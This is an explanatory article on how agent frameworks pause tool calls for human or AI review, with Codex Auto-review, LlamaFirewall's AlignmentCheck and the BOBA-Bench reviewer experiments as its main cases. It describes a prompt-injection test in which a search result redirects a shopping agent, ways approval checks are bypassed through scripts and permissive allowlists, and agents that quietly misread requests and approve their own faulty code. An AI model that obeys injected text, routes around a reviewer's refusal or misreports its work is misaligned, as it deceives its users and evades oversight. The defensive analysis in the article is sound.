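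Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a framework for evaluating models. Researchers often give agents risky tools on purpose in these evaluations. Inspect's approval policies match a tool call by the tool's name and, optionally, its arguments, then pass the call to a chain of approvers. An approver can approve, modify or reject the call, escalate it to the next approver, or terminate the test. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* gives an example in which the first approver allows commands on a list and passes the rest to a human. The built-in human approver can't modify a call because its interface has nowhere to type a new one.

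| Framework | What triggers a pause | What the reviewer sees | Can the reviewer edit the action? | Does the run survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with LangGraph | A call to a listed tool, subject to any condition | Tool name, arguments and description | Yes, if the policy allows it | Yes, with checkpoints in a database |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A call to a tool that needs approval | Tool name and arguments | No | Yes, if the application stores the state |
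| Microsoft Agent Framework | A tool call, a workflow request or an agent's output | The call, request or output | No for tool calls; feedback on outputs | Yes, from a checkpoint |
| Google ADK | A call to a tool that needs confirmation | A yes-or-no dialog, or a message from the developer | Only through a structured answer that the tool's code uses | Limited; needs resumption switched on, and two storage services don't work |
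| CrewAI, according to Rao | The end of a task | The task's output | No; the tools have already run | No |
| Inspect | A call that the policy sends to a human | Tool name and arguments, with code formatted for reading | Not with the built-in human approver | Not documented in the approval guide |

These frameworks also differ in what they do when nobody has made a decision. LangChain runs any tool that the policy doesn't mention, while Inspect rejects any call that no policy covers. Agno, another framework in Rao's comparison, cancels by default if a reviewer takes too long, but a developer can set it to approve instead.

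### What the reviewer still has to work out

In LangChain's example, the user wrote "old" and the model took this to mean more than 30 days. This implicit assumption appears in the arguments, but it looks like an ordinary part of the query and isn't marked as the model's addition. By default, the request doesn't include the user's instruction, so a reviewer who isn't also the user has nothing to compare the query with.

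Another example in the same guide begins with "Archive old orders, then delete them." Here the query deletes orders from before 1 January 2025, a quite different cut-off for the same word, "old". The model also proposes the archive file, which contains only an ID and a total for each order. This is toy code, but a real agent could make the same choice and permanently lose customers' names and addresses. A reviewer could spot the problem by comparing the archive with the table, if they knew what was in the table.

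Assumptions are harder to spot when a tool call's arguments are long, as when an agent passes a whole file such as auth.py in one argument. Scripts can hide an agent's choices completely. When Codex runs under Inspect in a mode where the model writes a script to call its tools, approval policies apply to the call that starts the script but not to the tool calls inside it.

Developers can give the reviewer more context. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.approval*, an approver function in Inspect receives the conversation so far and the message the model wrote with its call. A custom approver could therefore display the user's instruction beside the query. Inspect also lets a tool supply context for the reviewer, such as the text around a proposed edit. This context makes assumptions easier to notice but does not identify them for the reviewer.

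### Asking the agent to list its assumptions

A developer could make the agent do some of that work. In most of these frameworks, the simplest way is to add a required field to the tool itself. In LangChain, the SQL tool might become:

```python
@tool
def execute_sql(assumptions: list[str], query: str) -> str:
    """Run a SQL query. In `assumptions`, list every choice in the
    query that the user did not specify, with an alternative."""
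    return run_query(query)
```

The function never uses the list, but the model has to supply it with every call. Because the gate shows all the arguments, the reviewer sees the list without any further changes. In the example, it might read, "'Old' means created more than 30 days ago. Alternative: records of closed accounts." If the reviewer edits the query and corrects the list, LangChain's note to the model will include both.

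A custom pause in LangGraph could carry the same list in its data, and so could an interrupt in AG-UI, a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes a free-form field for extra data in each interrupt and a way to define the expected answer, so an interface could ask the reviewer to accept or correct each assumption separately. The protocol also links the agent's proposal, the person's answer and the result, which would leave a record of who agreed to what.

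A required field guarantees only that the model writes something, and an empty list is still valid. Requiring at least one item would prevent empty lists but encourage filler, such as the assumption that the database is running.

Like clarifying questions, the field can cover only the choices the model notices. The model might well notice more than Wen and colleagues' research agents did, since nobody had told those agents to look for gaps.

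The list also covers only one call. An agent writing the login page may have decided three calls earlier to keep sessions in memory, and it has no particular reason to mention that again. A reviewer might never see the choices behind calls that don't pause for approval.

The position of the field may matter too. Models tend to fill in arguments in the order the tool defines them. If the assumptions come first, as above, the model lists them before it writes the query and may miss any that arise as it writes. If they come last, the model can draw on the finished query, but it may justify what it has already written.

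A developer can roughly estimate how much the field misses by removing a known detail from each of several clear instructions and counting how often the agent lists the gap. Without such a test, a short, sensible list could make things worse, because a reviewer who reads three plausible assumptions may take them for the whole set and look less carefully at the query.

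## How does one agent check another's work during a run?

A framework can also send an agent's work to a second model for review. This reviewer agent responds within seconds, runs overnight and reads long files in full, so a developer can have it check far more than a person would be willing to. But it has no information about the user's wishes beyond what someone gives it. Whether it exposes another agent's assumptions depends on what it reads and what it has to decide.

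In the login run, a reviewer agent could judge a proposed action, such as a request to download the bcrypt package, before the harness carries it out. It could judge a draft output, such as the finished auth.py. It could also judge the reasoning behind either one, if the model wrote something like "bcrypt needs another package, so I'll use MD5". Without that reasoning, the reviewer would have to infer from the action or the code that the model had made a choice.

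### Actions: Auto-review in Codex

Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in the project folder and run commands there, but it can't use the network. It has to ask the user before doing anything else, which gets tiresome in a long run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people got around the interruptions. Some switched to a mode with no sandbox. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told Codex to allow every command that begins with "python", and one settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

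Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. The code and the written policy that the reviewer follows are open source, although the model behind it at launch, GPT-5.4 Thinking, is closed. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the following requests go to the reviewer:

- shell commands that need more permissions than the sandbox gives;
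- network requests that the sandbox blocks;
- edits to files outside the folders where the agent may write;
- calls to connected apps and services that need approval, for instance because they change something;
- visits to a new website in the agent's browser.

The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. It reads a shortened record of the conversation, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and results. It also sees the exact action the agent has proposed. It can run read-only checks to find out more, but rarely does.

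According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer assesses how risky an action is and how far the user has authorised it. The policy mainly covers leaking data, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing destruction. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical-risk actions. If the review fails, for example because Codex can't parse the reviewer's answer, the action doesn't run.

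When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the main agent and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must either find a substantially safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. An agent that repeatedly gets two refusals and then an approval would never reach the first limit, but it would reach the second at its fourteenth review.

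A user who disagrees with a refusal can pick the action from a list and approve one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user. People therefore handled three requests instead of 720, though the ratio depends on the work and the sandbox's setup.

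A 99 per cent approval rate is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the reviewer was right. OpenAI measured the rate on requests that users had approved, and Trębacz and colleagues themselves point out that users sometimes approve commands without understanding the consequences.

OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety on synthetic cases in which an overeager agent tried to transfer data that the user hadn't meant to send, weaken security, or do something irreversible. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of these actions. OpenAI ran the test itself and the cases were synthetic, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. This is still the most relevant of the published figures, because an overeager agent has often assumed a permission that nobody gave.

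Auto-review never checks routine work inside the sandbox, which made up about 93 per cent of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot. In the login run, an agent can therefore choose MD5, which comes with Python, and edit a file in the project folder without any check. Perversely, if it chooses the safer bcrypt, it may have to request a download, which the reviewer examines.

The reviewer also doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. Suppose the agent took "old" branches to mean those with no commits for a month, then asked to delete four of them from a shared server. The reviewer would have to judge the request from the branch names and the user's messages. It might well notice that the user never defined "old", but its job is to decide whether the deletion is dangerous and authorised, so it doesn't need to mention this if it approves.

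A developer could change that question, because Codex accepts a custom policy. OpenAI advises users to copy the whole default text before editing it. The developer could add an instruction telling the reviewer to refuse any destructive action that depends on an unconfirmed reading of the request. The agent could then use the reviewer's reasons to decide what to ask the user. Someone would have to test how many needless refusals the instruction caused, and it would still not affect the agent's choices inside the sandbox.

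Applications built with OpenAI's Agents SDK don't inherit Auto-review, as OpenAI notes in its guide to guardrails, so their developers have to supply their own reviewer.

### Drafts: a writer and a critic

The simplest way to review an output is a loop between two agents:

1. The writer receives the request and produces a draft.
2. The critic reads the request and the draft, and either approves the draft or lists its faults.
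3. If the critic lists faults, the writer revises the draft and the critic reads it again.
4. The program stops when the critic approves, or after a set number of turns.

In LangGraph, a developer can make the writer and the critic separate nodes, with a condition that sends the run back to the writer until the critic approves the work. Microsoft Agent Framework has a ready-made structure for this called group chat. An orchestrator chooses the next agent to speak in rotation, by a rule in code, or by asking another agent. Every participant sees the whole conversation. Group chat has been stable in Python and .NET since July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

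In a sample conversation from Microsoft's guide to group chat, a copywriter and a reviewer work on a slogan for an electric vehicle. The copywriter offers "Green Dreams, Zero Emissions". The reviewer finds this too abstract and suggests "Pure Power, Zero Impact". The copywriter adopts the suggestion, and the reviewer calls it excellent and approves it.

The conversation is only an illustration, but a real one could easily go wrong in the same ways. The reviewer approved its own slogan, so the final version had no independent check. The reviewer was supposed to check that slogans fit the brand, but the request contained no information about the brand, so it must have guessed what would fit. Neither agent questioned whether an ad can honestly claim that a car has zero impact.

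A review loop can also end before the reviewer has approved the final draft. Microsoft's example allows five turns, and the writer takes the first and last. If the reviewer had still wanted changes on turn four, the revised draft would have gone out without a review. Another example in the same guide ends the chat when the reviewer's latest message contains the letters "approve". A reviewer that wrote "I can't approve this yet" would end the chat and release the draft it had just rejected. It's safer to have the reviewer return its verdict in a separate yes-or-no field.

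A critic that checks assumptions needs a third verdict, "ask the user", in addition to approving the draft or sending it back. Suppose the critic finds that nobody has said how long a login session should last. If it sends the draft back, the writer has no more information than the critic and will probably replace one guess with another. The critic may then accept the new guess because it looks like a response to the criticism. Agent Framework's pauses for human input would let a developer add the third verdict.

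Dev Leader's *Multi-Agent Orchestration in Microsoft Agent Framework in C#* (2026) describes a larger loop in which a researcher, a critic and a writer repeat their work until it passes a set of quality gates. It argues for separate agents on the grounds that one agent can't critique its own work with fresh eyes. A critic in a group chat has its own instructions, but it reads everything the other agents wrote, including any justification for their choices. Its review would be more independent if it received only the request and the draft.

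In Agent Framework's magentic pattern, a manager agent makes a plan, assigns work to specialists, checks progress after each round and revises the plan if the team gets stuck. Microsoft's sample task for this pattern is to estimate the carbon dioxide emissions of three AI models. The task leaves out the source of the electricity, which could change the estimate severalfold. The manager checks whether the team is making progress, so it could accept a carbon figure for one country without questioning why the team chose it.

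### Debates and votes

In a debate, two or more agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and respond for a fixed number of rounds. Either they converge on an answer or a judge chooses one. Developers can build debates from the group chat parts, as *Group chat workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework* explains.

Debate should help expose assumptions that agents don't share, because an opponent has a reason to raise alternatives. But agents argue only about points on which they differ, so two agents that have both chosen MD5 will debate something else. To avoid this, a developer could tell one of them to find a different solution that also satisfies the request, and to explain what would change for the user. That agent would then be looking for a meaningful alternative, whose existence is the last condition of Wu's definition.

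Debate is less useful for choosing between the alternatives once they are known. For example, whether a session should last an hour or a week depends on what the developer wants, but a judge can only pick the side with the better arguments. If the judge doesn't report its choice, that choice becomes another unstated assumption.

A vote works without any discussion. Several agents answer the request separately, a program groups the answers that amount to the same thing, and the largest group wins. In Agent Framework, a concurrent workflow can send the request out and collect the answers. The benefit comes from errors cancelling out. If three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

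0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If three agents were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would raise accuracy to almost 90 per cent. If they always made the same errors, accuracy would stay at 80. For copies of one model, it is likely to fall in between, because they were trained the same way and tend to share some errors.

The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer. When the request leaves a choice open, a vote only finds the answer the model gives most often. If two agents hash passwords with bcrypt and one uses MD5, the split is evidence that the prompt didn't specify a hash function, and a person might want to choose one. ClarifyGPT used disagreement between programs in this way to trigger questions. A vote that returns only the winner discards that evidence, although showing the split to the user would take almost no extra work.

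Voting can't reveal an assumption that all the agents share. For example, if three agents each write a login system that keeps sessions in memory, they won't disagree about where to store sessions. Each extra agent also has to do the whole task, so voting suits short answers and single functions better than a run of several hours.

### Output guardrails

An output guardrail checks an agent's final answer and can stop it from reaching the user. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer writes a function that inspects the answer, often by calling a second agent. OpenAI's sample code shows the same pattern in an input guardrail, which checks the user's message instead. A small agent checks whether the user is asking for help with maths homework and returns true or false with its reasoning. If it returns true, the function triggers a "tripwire", which stops the run with an exception, and the application's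 code determines what the user sees.

A guardrail of this kind doesn't send the draft back for revision, as a critic does. It suits rules that an answer either breaks or doesn't, such as a ban on revealing customers' addresses. A developer could also have it stop any report that depends on an unstated interpretation of the question, and have the application show the user the possible interpretations.

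This would work better for research agents than for coding agents. A research agent's report is its final answer, so the guardrail can check all of it. For the tranexamic acid question, a guardrail given the question and the report might flag that the report was mostly about bleeding lungs, although the question never mentioned lungs. But a coding agent's final answer may be one sentence saying that the login system is ready, while the MD5 line is in a file the agent wrote long before the guardrail ran.

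Output guardrails also check only the agent that gives the final answer. If a planning agent chooses MD5 and hands the work to a coding agent, they don't check the plan. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain. For longer workflows, OpenAI advises putting checks next to the tools that have side effects. A check on the file-writing tool would at least receive the contents of auth.py.

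### Reviewing every commit

kenn-io's *roborev* is an open-source program that reviews each commit a coding agent makes. A setup command installs a hook, a small script that starts a review in the background after every commit while the agent keeps working. For these reviews, the program uses coding agents that the developer has already installed, such as Codex, Claude Code or OpenCode.

Developers can read the findings in a terminal and paste them into the agent's session. They can also run `roborev fix`, which has an agent fix the code and commit the changes, and the new commit gets its own review. The `refine` command repeats this cycle of fixes and reviews until the reviews pass or the loop reaches its limit. The `compact` command checks open findings against the current code, removes false positives and merges related issues.

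Reviews are more useful when agents commit often, and roborev's documentation recommends committing frequently, ideally after every turn of work. If the agent commits auth.py right after writing it, a reviewer could flag MD5 before other parts of the system store passwords the same way. But the review runs in the background, so the agent may have started on those parts before the finding appears.

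The project also makes it easy to use a different model for the review. Its sample settings send reviews to GLM-5.1 and fixes to Claude Sonnet. In roborev's newer review panel, several named reviewers examine the same change, and the tool merges their findings into one review. In a smaller project, anywhere-agents' *implement-review*, Claude prepares a change and Codex reviews it, and they repeat this until they have resolved the findings.

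The bigger problem is that the reviewer may not know what the developer wants. The review prompt in roborev includes the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and the commit messages. The agent has usually written both. A reviewer can tell from the diff alone that MD5 is a bad way to store passwords, because it's bad in nearly every project. But keeping sessions in memory is fine for a prototype and wrong for a service that runs on several machines, and the diff may not show which one the developer wants.

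A developer can supply that information in roborev's settings, in a field for project-specific review guidelines. The guidelines could include a fact ("this service runs on four servers") or an instruction to list choices that the specification doesn't cover. Review agents can also run read-only commands, so they could open a Spec Kit specification stored with the code. Without such guidelines or a specification, a review agent can find bugs but can't tell which of the coding agent's choices the developer asked for.

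Asking an agent to look for assumptions in general would probably produce too many findings. Cloudflare had this problem with ordinary bugs when its engineers first gave a model a diff and a rough prompt to find them. The model returned vague suggestions, syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The engineers then built a system on OpenCode that launches up to seven specialised reviewers for each merge request, which is a proposal to add a change to the main code. A similar system could give one reviewer only the job of comparing the change with the original request.

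### Reasoning: AlignmentCheck in LlamaFirewall

AlignmentCheck reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of security tools that Meta released in April 2025. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes it as an experimental defence against prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for the user's.

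After each step, AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's original request, a record of the earlier steps, and the action the agent has just chosen, with any reasoning the agent wrote for it. The record leaves out the direct outputs of tools so that malicious text in them is less likely to reach the model. The model describes what the agent is doing, explains whether this serves the request, and returns true if the agent is pursuing some other goal. The developer can then stop the run.

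In one test case, a shopping agent has a long list of Halloween items to buy. A search result contains the sentence "I want to start over", followed by an instruction to list the user's saved apartments. The agent writes down a false assumption, that the user has changed their request, and prepares to list the apartments. Six Llama models of different sizes each acted as the checker, and all flagged the step. The smallest model's explanation, about searching for product codes, made little sense, so its correct verdict may have been luck.

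AlignmentCheck catches that assumption because it leads the agent to an unrelated task. Most assumptions don't, and the checker is instructed to accept actions that are related to the request but "not directly aligned" with it, along with any doubtful case. Under these instructions, hashing passwords with MD5 is acceptable because it is clearly related to building a login system. Deleting the wrong old branch is also acceptable if the user asked for old branches to be deleted. The instructions make sense for a security tool that has to avoid stopping honest work, but they exclude nearly every assumption that a reviewer would want to find.

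Even with these lenient instructions, AlignmentCheck flagged some honest runs that would have succeeded. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, by replaying stored runs from ten agent models. With Llama 4 Maverick as the checker, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.6 to 2.9 per cent, but the false alarms also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed from 47.7 to 43.1 per cent. Much smaller checkers blocked many more honest runs, which is a problem for anyone hoping to run the check cheaply on their own machine, since it needs a separate model call for every action.

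Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck a "chain-of-thought auditor", but it can read only the reasoning that the agent writes out. In an AgentDojo run that they print as an example, the agent wrote no text beside its tool calls. AlignmentCheck still caught it visiting a website that the user hadn't mentioned, by reading the address in the tool call. If the provider hides the agent's reasoning, AlignmentCheck becomes another reviewer of actions, though it looks at every step and not just those that leave a sandbox.

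The LlamaFirewall package seems to have had little maintenance. In May 2026, piwheels' release page, *llamafirewall*, still listed version 1.0.3 of 29 May 2025 as the latest. People were still installing the package, and PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* recorded 6,256 downloads in a month.

A developer starting in late 2026 may find the design more useful than the package. Chennabasappa and colleagues print the checker's full instructions, and it takes the three inputs a reviewer needs to spot an assumption: the user's request, what the agent has done so far, and what it is about to do. The developer would have to replace the question about unrelated goals with one about choices the request leaves open, run the checker on a current model, and change the rule for doubtful cases. A checker should give the agent the benefit of the doubt if it can stop a run, but it can report more if it only adds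 entries to a list for the user.

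## How often are model reviewers right?

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested how well ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could judge whether finished code was correct. Half of the code was correct, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, and the models' verdicts were right 53 per cent of the time. The test is part of BOBA-Bench, a larger benchmark that measures what happens when an agent builds on its own unchecked work.

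### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench takes its tasks from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta looked for stretches of history in which developers had changed the code and its tests together. A language model then turned the new tests into a written specification, typically about 500 words long. The benchmark has 280 chains, each containing twenty specifications in their original order.

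The agent gets one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous request. It can write and run its own tests but never sees the developers' tests. When it submits its work, a separate program runs those hidden tests. The agent doesn't see the results, and it gets the next request whether or not its work passed. The paper uses "silent miss" for submitted work that fails the hidden tests for the current request. A regression occurs when the agent breaks a test that used to pass.

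A chain counts as complete if the code passes all the hidden tests after the last request. The agents completed 51 per cent of chains on average, from 39 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 per cent for Opus 5.5. Only 39 per cent of attempts had no misses or regressions at any point.

The paper's abstract reports that agents complete 95 per cent of requests taken one at a time, but its main results table gives 66 to 84 per cent. The paper never defines the 95 per cent. The closest match is an experiment in which agents handled a single request starting from the developers' own correct code, and the ten models averaged about 94.5 per cent. The lower figures come from chains of requests, where a request also counts as failed if an earlier mistake has not been fixed. Across all the chains, 73 per cent of requests ended with every test passing, 18 per cent had only old failures, and about 9 per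 cent had a new failure. Most of the gap therefore comes from earlier mistakes that the agents had not fixed.

The agents gained little from testing their own work. They ran tests before 97 per cent of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3 per cent compared with 8.6 per cent).

One failure began with an implicit assumption. In cleo, a library for command-line programs, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, markers that a programmer puts above a function to register it as a command. The next request was for a way to combine them on one function and didn't mention using one alone. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were only one commit old and wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve," but nobody was there to read it. The agent then rewrote two of the decorators so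 that they no longer worked alone. Its own tests passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. Keeping the old behaviour would also have satisfied the new request.

### The review experiment

For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same model. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 items without being told which model wrote each one. Reviewers could run the code and write tests, with a limit of 60 model calls per review, and could accept, reject or abstain.

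| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted (%) | Correct code rejected (%) | Pairs judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
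| GPT-6.1 | 41.6 | 57.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 8.6 |

The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one. Seven of the models accepted nearly everything. The three GPT models rejected much more, but GPT-6 Astra was about as likely to reject correct code as wrong code.

Most submissions in real use are correct, so a rejection is less informative than it was in this sample, where only half were correct. At the rate of new failures in the chains, 86 of every 1,000 submissions would be wrong. If the rates in the table carried over, Opus 5.5 would stop at most 20 of those 86 but also reject 71 correct submissions. GPT-6 Astra would stop at most 51 but also reject 534 correct ones. Fewer than one in ten of Astra's rejections would be justified, about the same share as if it had rejected submissions at random.

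The reviewers' own tests ran successfully in 94 to 98 per cent of reviews, but only 2 to 13 per cent of these test suites failed the wrong version and passed the correct one. A reviewer that overlooks a requirement when reading the code will probably also leave it out of its tests.

Some of the "wrong" code may also have been a reasonable reading of the request. A model re-examined 4,787 doubtful failures from the chains and attributed 795 of them to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Accepting such code would have been defensible, but the experiment would have counted it as an error. This can't explain most of the result, because even if about a sixth of the wrong implementations were of this kind, the lenient reviewers would still have accepted most of the others.

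### What a correct verdict is worth

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much agents gain from a verdict that is always right. If a hidden test failed after any of the first 19 requests, the agent got a message that external verification had failed. It then had one chance to repair the code, in a fresh conversation, before the next request.

This raised average chain completion from 51 to 59 per cent. The gains ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models they were small enough to be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agent no longer having the conversation in which it wrote the code, so it had to work out how the code functioned before changing it.

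When the message named the failing tests, Opus 5.5 repaired 45 per cent of its misses in one round, compared with 17 per cent when the message reported only that something had failed. Repeating the less specific message for up to four rounds raised the repair rate to 29 per cent. However, naming the tests led to larger changes, which broke other tests more often.

The researchers then made the simulated supervisor raise false alarms, this time with one continuous conversation per chain. With GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit. In the review experiment, the GPT models rejected about half of the correct code and, unlike the simulated supervisor, also missed many real failures, so an agent that relied on their verdicts would probably gain little.

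A developer can give an agent much better information by running the program and reporting what went wrong. Cuadron and Gupta recommend doing this before making the next request if it depends on the result. The next request failed roughly twice as often after a silent miss, but after a successful repair it failed no more often than on correct code.

### Do several agents beat one?

Developers often respond to unreliable agents by adding more of them, which creates new ways to fail. Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued these in MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which sorts failures into 14 types. An apparent early version drew on more than 200 logs from seven frameworks. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), that version attributed 42 per cent of failures to specifications, 37 per cent to misalignment between agents and 21 per cent to the verification of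 results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection now holds 1,642 logs.

The frameworks include AutoGen and CrewAI. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes MAST's conclusion that better models alone will be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy". Newer models have replaced those available in 2025, so the percentages may have changed.

One of MAST's failure types is going ahead despite an ambiguity instead of asking for clarification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents' runs and put the share of this type at 6.8 per cent and that of approving wrong output at 9.1 per cent. The first figure could be too low, because whoever labels the logs can count only the ambiguities they notice.

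MAST describes how teams of agents fail, but a developer also needs to know whether a team does better than one agent. A fair comparison gives the single agent a similar amount of computation, for example by letting it answer several times and taking the most common answer. *PACE* (2026) pooled 360 comparisons between teams and single-agent methods of this kind. The teams scored about 5 percentage points lower on average and did better in only 24 per cent of the comparisons. In a separate experiment, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with two to three times the computation of a single agent only tied with it.

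Other results favour teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared methods using up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. Repeated sampling from one model reached 68.7 per cent accuracy, debate reached 70.0, and a system that combined five different models over four rounds reached 71.4. The gains are small, and the best result can't be credited to the exchange between agents alone, because that system also mixed models.

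Debate usually starts with several independent answers, and a simple vote over those answers already provides much of the benefit. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues concluded that voting accounts for most of the gains other researchers had attributed to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly found that debate beat voting only slightly with freely downloadable models.

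*Debate or Vote* (2025) also gives a mathematical explanation. In its model, each agent updates its belief after reading the others' answers, and the agents' average accuracy follows a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. An individual debate can correct or spread an error, but another round doesn't raise the expected accuracy. In an experiment on older models, reported in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), accuracy fell as the agents debated for more rounds before voting.

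### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40 per cent of wrong submissions. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. But if a mistake that fools one tends to fool the other, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.4, this gives 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.256. Adding the second reviewer reduces the misses from 40 per cent to about 26, instead of to 16. With a correlation of 1, it would catch nothing new.

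The second reviewer also raises false alarms. If each reviewer rejects 10 per cent of correct code and either one can block a submission, the pair rejects about 15 per cent at the same correlation.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.39 among nine models acting as judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

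k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. For this panel, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families or changing their prompts did not remove the shared errors.

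Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so that option often won the vote.

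Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, including some pairs from different companies with no known connection. That study used models from the Llama 3 period, but BOBA-Bench shows a similar pattern in current models. When two of its agents both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. Some of this overlap must come from hard requests, which can make two models fail for different reasons.

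Models are especially poor at finding their own mistakes. In the review experiment, the three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52 per cent of other models', although nobody had told them which model wrote the code. The reviewer should therefore be a different model from the one that wrote the code, although the two will still share some blind spots.

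### When review helps

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason why extra agents often add little. They use the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. If one agent reads the evidence and passes its conclusions to a second, the second can't have more information about the evidence than the first had. A single agent should therefore do at least as well as several if it has the same reasoning budget and makes perfect use of what it has read.

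In experiments on questions that require several steps of reasoning, single agents mostly did better than multi-agent systems, except when the reasoning budget was very small. According to *PACE*, multi-agent systems led by 7.7 points when each budget was 100 tokens, but single agents led from 500 tokens upwards. Some of the models tested, such as Gemini 2.5, are no longer current.

The theorem doesn't apply to a reviewer that has information the first agent lacked, such as a set of tests written by the project's developers. In a variant of the BOBA-Bench experiments, Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project, where the agents could run them. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable results. Those tests would have caught the mistake in cleo. The reviewers in the main experiment could also run tests, but mostly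 had to invent the important ones themselves.

A reviewer can also consult documents or a person that the first agent didn't. The theorem assumes that the first agent made perfect use of everything in front of it, so when it didn't, a reviewer can help just by rereading the same material. Tran and Kiela expect teams of agents to become competitive with a single agent when the single agent handles a long context badly, as may happen late in a long coding run.

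Review may also be easier when the question is narrower. Auto-review, which judges one action at a time against a written policy, refused 90.3 per cent of the overeager actions in OpenAI's own test. The test's tasks are too different from BOBA-Bench's to compare the results directly, but deciding whether the user authorised a deletion requires much less knowledge than deciding whether a whole feature works.

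Using several agents can also help when the work divides into separate parts. *PACE* cites gains from having several agents find financial information in parallel, but losses on software and planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. A team of reviewers may therefore work best if each one checks a different aspect of a change, though these studies didn't test this.

### Correct code can still contain assumptions

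All these experiments score agents against a known answer, but an unstated choice, such as the length of a login session, often has no single right answer. A reviewer may be right to accept the code and still fail to flag the choice for the developer.

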